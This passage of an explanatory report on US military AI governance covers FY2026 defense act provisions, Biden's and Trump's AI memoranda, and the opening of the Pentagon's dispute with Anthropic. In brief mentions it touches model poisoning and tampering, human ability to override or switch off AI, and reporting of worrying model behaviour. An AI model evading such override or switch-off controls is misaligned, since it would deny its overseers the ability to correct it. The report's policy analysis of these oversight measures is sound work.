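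Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver of the senior review. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. Congress placed this requirement in title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of military law, as section 130g, as CustomsMobile's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025) shows.

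The same section amended the annual lists, so the Pentagon must now include any weapon that is undergoing a legal review, has failed one or had its review waived by the Pentagon. This matters because the waiver clause in the 2023 directive no longer rules out waiving the legal review.

| | Section 251 (fiscal 2024) | Section 1066 (fiscal 2025) | Section 1061 (fiscal 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the duty | A change to the directive | The calendar | A waiver |
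| Deadline | 30 days after the change | 31 December each year from 2025 | 30 days after the waiver |
| Form | Briefing | Unclassified report; classified annex allowed | Unclassified written notice; classified annex allowed |
| Applies to a successor directive | No mention | Yes | Yes |
| End date | None | 31 December 2029 | None |

Section 251 does not mention a successor to Directive 3000.09, which might matter if the Pentagon cancelled the directive and issued a new policy under another number. A Pentagon lawyer could then argue that nobody had "modified" the directive. The argument would be weak, since cancelling a rule changes it about as much as anyone can, but it may be enough because the question is unlikely to reach a judge.

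An unclassified report is also not necessarily public. Sections 1066 and 1061 require only that their documents go to the committees. When Congress wanted a report made public, as with the AI Futures Steering Committee described below, it added a separate sentence requiring publication.

### One waiver, followed through all three

Suppose a crisis has begun and the Army wants to send the rocket-launcher drone from the earlier example abroad, but the senior review would take months. On 1 March 2027 the deputy secretary signs a waiver, which the Army expects to need for six months.

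Section 251 does not apply, because the directive's text has not changed.

Under section 1061, the four committees should have a written notice by 31 March with the reason, a description of the drone and the figure of six months. They would not necessarily learn how many drones the Army was sending, where they were going or what the tests had shown. An official might include all of that in the notice or its classified annex, but could also comply by describing the drone in a single sentence.

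The annual report due on 31 December 2027 would then repeat some of this, including the drone in its list of waivers with the date 1 March. If the Pentagon had also waived the legal review, that would be a second reason for the drone to be on the list.

Suppose the crisis continues, and on 31 August 2027 the deputy secretary extends the waiver for two years. Section 1061 covers any waiver and counts the notice deadline from the day it "is issued". The committees would get a second notice if Pentagon lawyers treated the extension as a new waiver, but not if they treated it as a continuation of the old one. The annual report may not inform them either, because each report after the first covers only the time since the previous one. The December 2028 report could therefore omit a waiver issued in March 2027 that was still in force. By then the drone could have been in the field for almost two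 years without passing the senior review, and the last document required to mention it would be a year old.

Basumallik and colleagues identified this gap and proposed a modest fix that would require a new notice whenever a waiver outlasts its predicted duration and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. In the meantime, a committee aide who had kept the first notice could ask in September whether the waiver had ended, but only if the aide remembered to do so.

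The committees would learn even less if the Army never needed a waiver. A program office has nothing to report under any of the three sections if it classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous or relies on the exemption for supervised defenses. A secretary could also remove the senior review from the directive. Section 251 would then require one briefing within 30 days after the change, and after that there would be no approvals or waivers to report.

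The update that Trump ordered in June 2026 was the first obvious occasion for a section 251 briefing. If Hegseth had signed it on its due date, 3 September, the committees should have received the briefing by 3 October. There is no public sign that they did.

### The fiscal 2026 act's deadlines

The reporting duties concern weapons, but most of the fiscal 2026 act's other AI provisions apply to models and software, including the commercial models that the directive does not cover.

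| Section | What Congress ordered | Deadlines in 2026 | Later deadlines | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | A team to assess AI models | 1 June: set up the team | 1 January 2027: name lead offices; 1 June 2027: finish the framework; 1 January 2028: assess major systems | 31 December 2030 |
| 1535 | The AI Futures Steering Committee | 1 April: set up the committee | 31 January 2027: report | 31 December 2027 |
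| 1534 | A task force on AI sandboxes | 1 April: set up the task force; 1 August: brief Congress | None | 1 January 2030 |
| 1513 | A security framework for AI contractors | 16 June: status update | None; the change to contracting rules has no date | None |
| 1532 | A ban on DeepSeek and related products | 17 January: remove them | None | None |

### The model assessment team and the 500-user threshold

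Section 1533 requires a "cross-functional team" headed by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the Pentagon's central AI office. Its members come from the military services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and other offices. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the team must write a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon already uses, and guidelines for judging those it may buy. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles.

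Congress did not set any of those standards. The section would seem to allow a framework that accepted a model even if it mistook one truck in five for a rocket launcher, as long as the team documented that error rate. The team must also match the depth of an assessment to "ultimate use case-based risk", a phrase that Basumallik and colleagues complain Congress left undefined. Matching depth to risk is still a good idea, since drafting a memo and ranking targets carry different risks.

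Once the framework exists, the Pentagon has to assess every "major" AI system with it. A system counts as major only if it passes all of these tests:

1. It is part of an important information system, or materially affects one. An information system is important if the government rates it high-impact or if a breach would do serious harm.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's own business, such as personnel work.

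A system that the Pentagon uses only for research or testing, and has not deployed, does not count.

The second test is odd because a writing assistant with 30,000 users easily meets it, while a model that sixty officers at one headquarters use to choose targets does not, although a mistake there could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues also object that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them. The Pentagon team's framework is meant for models in current use generally, so officials could apply it to a small targeting system, but section 1533 doesn't require them to.

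The section has a better reporting arrangement than most. The secretary must brief the committees within 30 days of completing each of the four steps in the table. But because the 30 days run from completion, the secretary would not have to brief them on the team if the Pentagon never set it up. The timetable is also slow for such a fast-moving subject, because nobody has to finish assessing a major system until two years after the act became law. By 30 June 2030, six months before the team ends, the secretary must name an office to take over its work. Congress then receives yearly reports on that office's activities for three years.

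### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials whose main job is to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or reach artificial general intelligence. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs, and the members include the services' second-ranking officers and several under secretaries. Congress did not define artificial general intelligence, which Lawfare says commonly means AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking.

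The committee must also forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries will do with it, and study how it will affect commanders. It then has to produce a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails to maintain, "to the extent practical, appropriate human decision making" (AGORA's text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as it is in Directive 3000.09, and "to the extent practical" loosens the requirement further. DefenseScoop (2025) highlighted a more specific duty, to assess whether people can override AI through technical or policy controls. Such an assessment would be useful for systems already in service.

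The committee has to meet at least once every three months and report by 31 January 2027. Even if the Pentagon set it up on time, it might meet only three or four times before the report was due. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, so it is the only document in the set that outsiders can expect to read. All the section's requirements end on 31 December 2027, so if the Pentagon had not written the report by then, it would no longer have to.

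Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to get the committee moving with a letter to Hegseth on 3 March 2026. He wrote about the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days (Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wanted the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, examine Chinese security practices and consider how somebody might sabotage a frontier model, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

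### Sandboxes

Section 1534 defines a sandbox as a secure computing environment where staff can try out AI tools without affecting the systems the military depends on. The task force, again under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, has to find out what users across the department need and match those needs to existing tools. It also has to use department-wide licenses to save money and speed up the security approvals that software needs before it can run. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) does not restrict what anyone may do with a model afterwards.

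Basumallik and colleagues praised Congress for designing the sandboxes for beginners as well as engineers, but noted that the section includes little about how a successful experiment would move into real operations. Testing would be most useful during that transition, because a tool that works in isolation may fail on messy live data.

### Security rules for AI contractors

Section 1513 requires the secretary to develop a framework of physical and cyber security to protect AI that the Pentagon acquires from theft and tampering. The framework covers a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), source code and training data. It must address risks that include insiders, poisoned data and adversaries who interfere with a model. The strictest tier is for the most capable systems, which skilled hackers would most want, and its protections should resemble those of the government's own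 national security systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

The Pentagon must then change its acquisition rules, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework. Congress set no date for this. It also told the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and Basumallik and colleagues expect Hegseth to favor speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A secretary with that view could follow Congress's instruction and still require very little of the companies. Section 1512, a neighboring provision, sets firmer deadlines for the Pentagon's own AI security. It requires a department-wide policy within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

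Section 1513 does not directly require a company to tell the Pentagon if someone steals its model. The framework must cover "incident reporting procedures", but the Pentagon decides what they are. In the autumn of 2026, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would set reporting requirements. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior by a model, and would have to recertify the accuracy of their information at least every 90 days. The bill would also give the Pentagon 180 days to write the rules, while section 1513 sets no deadline for writing them.

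### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532, the firmest of the AI provisions, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and devices within 30 days. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. Contractors may not use these products in their work for the Pentagon but may use them elsewhere in their business.

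The ban is narrower than summaries tend to suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a prohibition on AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the secretary only has to "consider" guidance against other companies based in those countries or on certain government blacklists. If the secretary issues none, other Chinese models remain lawful under this section. The section also doesn't mention models that other firms have built on DeepSeek's publicly downloadable ones.

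The secretary may also waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations or "mission critical functions". Unlike a waiver under Directive 3000.09, this one requires no notice to Congress. Section 6604 requires a similar removal of DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems and gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write the guidelines, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604*.

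### Which deadlines the Pentagon met

By early December 2026, every 2026 deadline in the table had passed, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met any of them. The steering committee is the best-documented case. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the Pentagon had set it up by 1 April or held a meeting. They did not treat this as proof of a breach, because Congress had not required the Pentagon to announce either step.

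The status update on contractor security, the sandbox briefing and the report on AI security would also have gone to committees, as would the first annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, which was due at the end of 2025. The four committees presumably know which of these arrived, but nobody else can easily tell.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's staff set up a GenAI.mil Task Force, named after the Pentagon's chatbot platform, to place technical experts with military units for a 180-day pilot. This probably does not meet the requirement for a sandbox task force, which has a different job and runs until 2030. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* does not connect the two.

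The office that has to do most of the work is better documented. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the responsible-AI division inside the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's organization. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The plan's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

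These figures predate the 1 June deadline for the assessment team and describe a different body. The Pentagon could staff the new team from elsewhere, but Congress put the officer who was short of people for the old council in charge of both the assessment team and the sandbox task force.

### Planning or paperwork

Basumallik and colleagues make a reasonable case that the new bodies could force the Pentagon to plan. The department's programs compete for the attention of a few leaders, and a committee with a deadline from Congress gives those leaders a reason to work on a problem they would otherwise put off. Basumallik and colleagues note that earlier committees of this kind helped the Pentagon act on software modernization and autonomous systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the contractor security section, welcomed section 1533, saying "oversight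 can’t be ad hoc". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations. If Daniels is right, commanders have their own reasons to want the assessments.

Basumallik and colleagues also describe how the effort could fail. Congress gave the steering committee no staff or budget of its own, and the committee's members already have full-time jobs. They may send deputies, who may write a report that answers each of Congress's questions but leaves the hard disagreements for later.

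Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). Michael, a Pentagon official, told an audience that AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Faster drafting is welcome for a routine inventory, but less so for the steering committee's report, which is valuable mainly because senior people have to argue over it before they sign.

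Congress could have attached stronger conditions to the AI bodies, as it did elsewhere in the same act. Section 1509, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, limits money for a major command-and-control program until the secretary supplies a framework for managing it. Section 1507 forbids the secretary to eliminate certain cyber testing teams without first giving Congress a certification. Congress also wrote a substantive rule. Tech Policy Press describes a section that reserves an "inherently governmental function" for federal employees and the armed forces, apparently aimed at companies that wanted to sell missile defense as a subscription. The article criticizes Congress for ignoring the same business model in surveillance and targeting.

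The lighter treatment of AI was probably deliberate. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists the sandboxes and the planning for advanced AI under the heading "Accelerates Safe, Mission-Driven AI Adoption." The act also wrote all or parts of 15 of Trump's executive orders into law, according to the committee's *The FY26 NDAA*, and few members would have expected it to restrain his Pentagon's use of AI. Stanley (2026), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, told the committee in May that the remaining question was how to scale the technology to more than three million users.

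So far the evidence supports the skeptics' doubts about the assessment team, which has the most demanding work and depends on an understaffed office. That office's place in the hierarchy is also insecure. A 2021 memo made its chief the department's senior official for data and AI, but the Pentagon has since realigned the post, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes. The steering committee is harder to judge until its report appears. A report that named the uses for which a person must be able to override a model, and the office that checks that they can, would be a real advance on anything the Pentagon has published. Banks's letter suggests that at least one senator will notice if the report doesn't appear.

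Only a new act of Congress can repeal or amend these provisions, but some expire on their own. The steering committee ends in 2027, the annual weapons reports in 2029, the sandbox task force at the start of 2030 and the assessment team at the end of 2030. The waiver notices, the briefings on changes to the directive, the contractor security section and the DeepSeek ban have no end date. The committees learn of a change or breach mainly from the Pentagon. They can enforce the provisions only through hearings, nominations and funding, since a court is unlikely to hear a complaint about a missing report.

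## Executive orders and presidential memoranda on military AI, 2023 to 2026

A president can revoke executive orders and presidential memoranda alone, but not the AI provisions in the defense acts. President Biden banned some military and intelligence uses of AI and required safeguards for others. President Trump reversed this approach, revoking Biden's executive order in January 2025 and national security memorandum in June 2026 and replacing them with a policy that puts fast adoption first.

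### Biden's order and the 2024 memorandum

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 required White House officials to prepare a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses (Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued rules for other agencies.

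The memorandum, NSM-25, followed on 24 October 2024 and ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Much of it aimed to get more AI into use. Biden warned in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the country would lose ground to competitors if it did not act with "responsible speed". He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to work out how to simplify purchasing so they could choose from "a wide range of AI systems".

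Most of the detailed restrictions were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- profile or track people solely because they exercised protected rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion;
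- detect a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason;
- infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence that rests only on AI output without a sufficient warning;
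- take people out of actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

The bans on unlawful censorship and unlawful discrimination added little, since the law already forbade both. The rule on casualty estimates went beyond existing law, because using an untested estimate is not necessarily illegal.

The framework also had a second tier of "high-impact" uses, which agencies could continue only with safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, civil liberties or national security, among other things. Examples included real-time biometric tracking for military action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and malicious software that spreads by itself. Before using such a system, an agency had to write a risk assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators,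 including on how to avoid relying on it too much. If the tests did not confirm that the system worked and that its risks were under control, the agency was not supposed to use it.

The framework left weapons to Directive 3000.09, but this tier probably filled part of the directive's gap on planning software. The framework's "non-exhaustive" examples did not include target lists, but its general definition very likely covered a list of buildings to bomb. If it did, the Pentagon had to test the software that produces such lists under realistic conditions before using it.

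An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the safeguards for a particular system for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nine bans. The officer had to inform the department head and the national security adviser of each waiver within three days, and the Pentagon was to publish the number of waivers every year.

Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, so he had little time to carry it out. Agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and set up a governance board, so his own officials were responsible for those tasks. The first 90-day tasks came due two days after he left. Agencies did not have to apply the safeguards to high-impact AI until 22 April 2025, under a president who disliked the rules. The first progress reports to the president were due that July.

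### The rescission of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "global AI dominance" the policy and told officials to review what agencies had done under the old order.

NSM-25 was a separate document from the order that had called for it, so it remained formally in force for more than sixteen months after that order was revoked. It is unclear how closely the Pentagon followed it during that time. A rule under presidential review can go unenforced without being repealed, because the officials who would ordinarily ask about compliance work for the president who is reviewing it.

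### Hegseth's memo of January 2026

NSM-25 was still in force on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wanted the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". He started seven flagship projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's staff would rank a wider set of projects by speed and impact, and budget officials would review any military exercise that did not make meaningful use of AI.

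Hegseth also gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. AI companies normally sell their models under usage policies, which list what customers may not do. Hegseth wrote that the department needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The "any lawful use" term later became central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

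While the framework was in force, a vendor that accepted the contract term gave up its own usage policy but could still point to the government's ban on untested casualty estimates. Now that the framework is gone, the vendor has to accept any use that the law allows, and Congress has written little law on the subject.

The memo also redefined "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under the new definition, models should not have ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and vendors should not restrict lawful uses. Neither requirement concerns whether a model is accurate enough to use near civilians. Defense One (2026) overstated the text a little when it listed responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy set out to eliminate, but Hegseth did name testing and certification among the areas where officials should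 remove blockers.

He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". Read literally, that would include Directive 3000.09 and almost all of the Pentagon's other internal rules on AI. The directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive its senior review, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the board cannot. The board clearly cannot waive the statutory duties in the defense acts, which makes those modest reporting provisions somewhat more valuable than they look.

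### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. One sentence in it rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the framework and may include guidance that departments had written to carry it out. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) presented the memorandum as a response to the quarrel with Anthropic.

The White House text sets out four pillars of the policy. "Adoption" requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff broad access to frontier models without delay. "Adaptation" means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and building systems inside government where security or the mission rules those out. "Assurance" requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies to ensure that no company can block a system the forces depend on. "Accountability"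 forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying those limits.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine, including untested casualty estimates | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Realistic tests before any high-impact use; a civilian institute also offers companies voluntary tests of frontier models | "Rigorous" testing of all AI, by standard methods that officials had 120 days to submit |
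| Reporting | Yearly reports to the president for at least five years; a yearly inventory of high-impact uses for the White House; a published count of waivers | A report to the White House on each exception to the rule on ending contracts; anything more depends on a later governance policy |
| Vendors' power to limit or switch off a system | No rule in the public text | No company may be able to block, disable or materially change a system without the government's approval |
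| Civil liberties | Designated officials in each agency review misuse and report at least once a year | Commanders and agency heads are responsible; no separate overseer |

The larger change in testing is that the framework made a satisfactory test a condition of high-impact use, whereas NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing but does not specify what happens if a system fails. The change in who does the testing is smaller. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, contrasts Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). But NSM-25 assigned the civilian body only the voluntary tests for dangers to the public, such as help with making biological weapons, and left each agency to test the systems it meant to use.

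Under NSM-25, the public received a few facts, such as the number of waivers, but NSPM-11 does not require agencies to publish anything comparable.

### Vendors who can switch a system off

The most original part of NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no vendor "possesses the capability" to cut off the Pentagon's access to a model during a war, "through contractual clauses or other means". A company that runs a model on its own servers could otherwise do so, perhaps by accident or because its executives objected to the war.

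A clause can forbid a company to switch off a model, but the company could do so anyway. Running the model on government-controlled computers would prevent this more reliably. The company would still supply updates, though, and a new version might refuse tasks that the old one accepted. The government would have to test each version for material changes, which is one reason the memorandum's requirements for speed and assurance may conflict.

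NSPM-11 does not contain the words "any lawful use". Lawyers have read its language about a company's capability to "prevent use" as covering usage policies, though that reading is open to argument. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's targets as AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

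Trump directed the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with firms that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the four pillars. The officials can terminate for default, if the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The instruction also covers subcontractors, but it applies only as far as the law permits and has no deadline.

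The memorandum does not define "pattern". It also does not limit the relevant conduct to work under the contract in question, so a firm's refusal to serve one agency might count against it at another. Agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing, urgent operations and sharing intelligence on threats. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but they do not have to report it to Congress.

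### The 90-day and 120-day tasks

Trump attached deadlines to eleven tasks. Four were due on 3 September 2026:

- the update of Directive 3000.09;
- a governance policy for AI in national security systems;
- a classified annex;
- a plan for more computing power, including a range for testing AI.

Seven more were due on 3 October:

- faster purchasing of models from several vendors;
- partnerships to help companies protect their models from theft and copying;
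- shared exchanges of data and models between agencies;
- a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on;
- a training curriculum;
- a joint strategy for managing AI risk;
- standard methods for testing and evaluation.

As of early December 2026, officials do not appear to have publicly announced completing any of the eleven. Some results would not be public anyway, because the annex is secret and the testing methods go to the White House before any publication. But there was no obvious reason to hide a curriculum or a talent reserve.

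The closest thing to a visible product came from the Pentagon's contracting policy office. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that the office's principal director had sent acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI that fits Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The guidance relates to the ban on ideological bias, but it is not one of the eleven tasks.

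The governance policy is the most important of the missing documents because it is the only one that could replace the whole framework. Trump asked for it to match, where appropriate, the rules for other agencies in OMB's memorandum M-25-21. Those rules include risk management for high-impact AI, according to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-21* (2025). A policy that copied them faithfully would restore a good part of what NSPM-11 removed. But Trump rescinded the old rules immediately and allowed 90 days for new ones, which left a gap that seems to have outlasted the deadline.

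### The case for speed

The administration's argument starts with the military's dependence on single suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blames Biden's NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies that left our warfighters exposed" and points to agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies for work on its classified networks. With eight suppliers, no single firm's outage, bankruptcy or objection can stop an operation. The argument is sound, but the blame is misplaced because NSM-25 also called for competition and a wide choice of systems.

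The administration also objects to giving a private company a veto, because commanders answer to an elected president while a company's executives answer to its shareholders. On this view, elected officials should set any limits on how the country's forces use AI. Nguyen accepts much of this but points out that NSPM-11 leaves open whether the executive, the courts or Congress decides what "lawful" means. He would have Congress decide.

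Supporters also say that NSPM-11 keeps people answerable for what AI does. Horowitz, whose office updated Directive 3000.09 in 2023, sees "more continuity than change" between the two memoranda. He writes that experts in both parties have long argued for a human chain of command, with commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. He questions whether this White House will respect the limits on its own power. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it had support beyond the administration's usual allies.

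### The critics' case

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework Trump removed gave agencies concrete steps for protecting rights. It says the replacement, NSPM-11, pays "lip service" to rights and hardly explains how to protect them.

EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in NSPM-11, which tells agencies to respect laws on those citizens' privacy and civil liberties. Many of those protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum cannot reduce anyone's constitutional rights, and another part of the same paragraph refers to the Constitution without that restriction. But the phrase could affect which cases an analyst thinks to check.

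Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is more favorable to the memorandum but reaches a similar conclusion about enforcement. It ranks the bans on censorship, bias and surveillance among the clearest civil liberties commitments in American AI policy, but finds that no dedicated body or reporting requirement supports them, which leaves enforcement entirely to commanders and agency heads.

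The central dispute is whether holding commanders responsible after a strike can replace checks beforehand. Suppose a model estimates that a building is empty, a commander orders a strike on it, and forty people die. NSPM-11 makes the commander accountable. But a commander can judge the model only with evidence about how often it is wrong, and the framework's rules were designed to produce that evidence before anyone relied on the model. Other military rules on estimating civilian harm may still require some of it. Unless they do, or the promised testing methods arrive, the commander may be accountable for relying on a model whose error rate nobody has measured. The critics have the better argument so far, though the administration could weaken it by publishing a serious governance policy.

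### What a reversal leaves in place

Much military AI policy survived the change of president. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term. They require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means in part that a system can be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways. Biden's Pentagon kept the principles and wrote them into the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

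Neither Hegseth's memo nor NSPM-11 mentions the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, so they appear to be in force on paper. The Department of the Air Force's website lists the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI and a plan guided by the principles, though this is weak evidence that anyone applies them. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy. The "equitable" principle, which asks the Pentagon to minimize unintended bias, looks the most vulnerable to reinterpretation.

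Officials kept the earlier policies that helped them move quickly. In the same memo, Hegseth ordered every part of the department to comply with a Biden-era memorandum on data sharing from May 2021. He kept the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and gave it power to direct the release of data. Any office that refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal. Existing program money and staff also carried over. Under NSM-25, each agency's chief AI officer had to promote AI and manage its risks, but Hegseth changed the office's job, calling for a "Wartime CDAO" who would accelerate delivery.

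The framework gave AI duties to privacy and civil liberties officers, whose oversight posts Congress created by statute, and told them to include AI waivers in the annual reports that a 2007 law already required. The officers and their reports also remain, but the instruction to include the waivers ended with the framework.

Trump has had more success than Biden in turning orders into law. The fiscal 2026 defense act enacted 15 executive orders in full or in part, and the House Armed Services Committee names ten of them. None of the ten is specifically about AI, but the orders on defense purchasing and drones affect it. The act requires the Pentagon to consider off-the-shelf commercial products before it starts costly programs of its own, which supports the preference for commercial AI in NSPM-11. That requirement would remain until Congress repealed it, even if a later president revoked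 the purchasing order.

The same act permanently abolished the Pentagon's diversity, equity and inclusion offices and programs. Hegseth's rule against ideological tuning in AI models rests only on his memo and Trump's orders, so a successor could quickly drop it. The committee's summary lists achievements of the party in power, and the act may borrow little from some of the 15. Even so, Biden's framework could be ended with one sentence because Congress had never enacted it.

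Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A statute that banned only "unlawful" surveillance would repeat existing law. Congress would have to specify which kinds of AI surveillance to ban, and agreeing on them is the difficult part.

Members of Congress who want to investigate military AI may find companies less forthcoming. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, contractors must also withhold any communications that the White House or the agency decides are privileged. If a committee asked an AI company how the Pentagon uses its model, the company would therefore have to tell the White House about the request.

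Any president can change or revoke these orders and memoranda alone by signing a new document, and none of them expires on its own. The public learns of a change if the White House publishes it, but a breach may never become known outside the agency concerned. Only the president and agency heads can compel compliance, because neither the 2024 framework nor NSPM-11 gives outsiders a right they could enforce in court.

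## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, refused to accept the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth ordered into the Pentagon's AI contracts in January 2026. The Pentagon could have just bought its AI elsewhere, but it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets it exclude a supplier because the supplier's product might be sabotaged or subverted. The Pentagon issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

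### The contract and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

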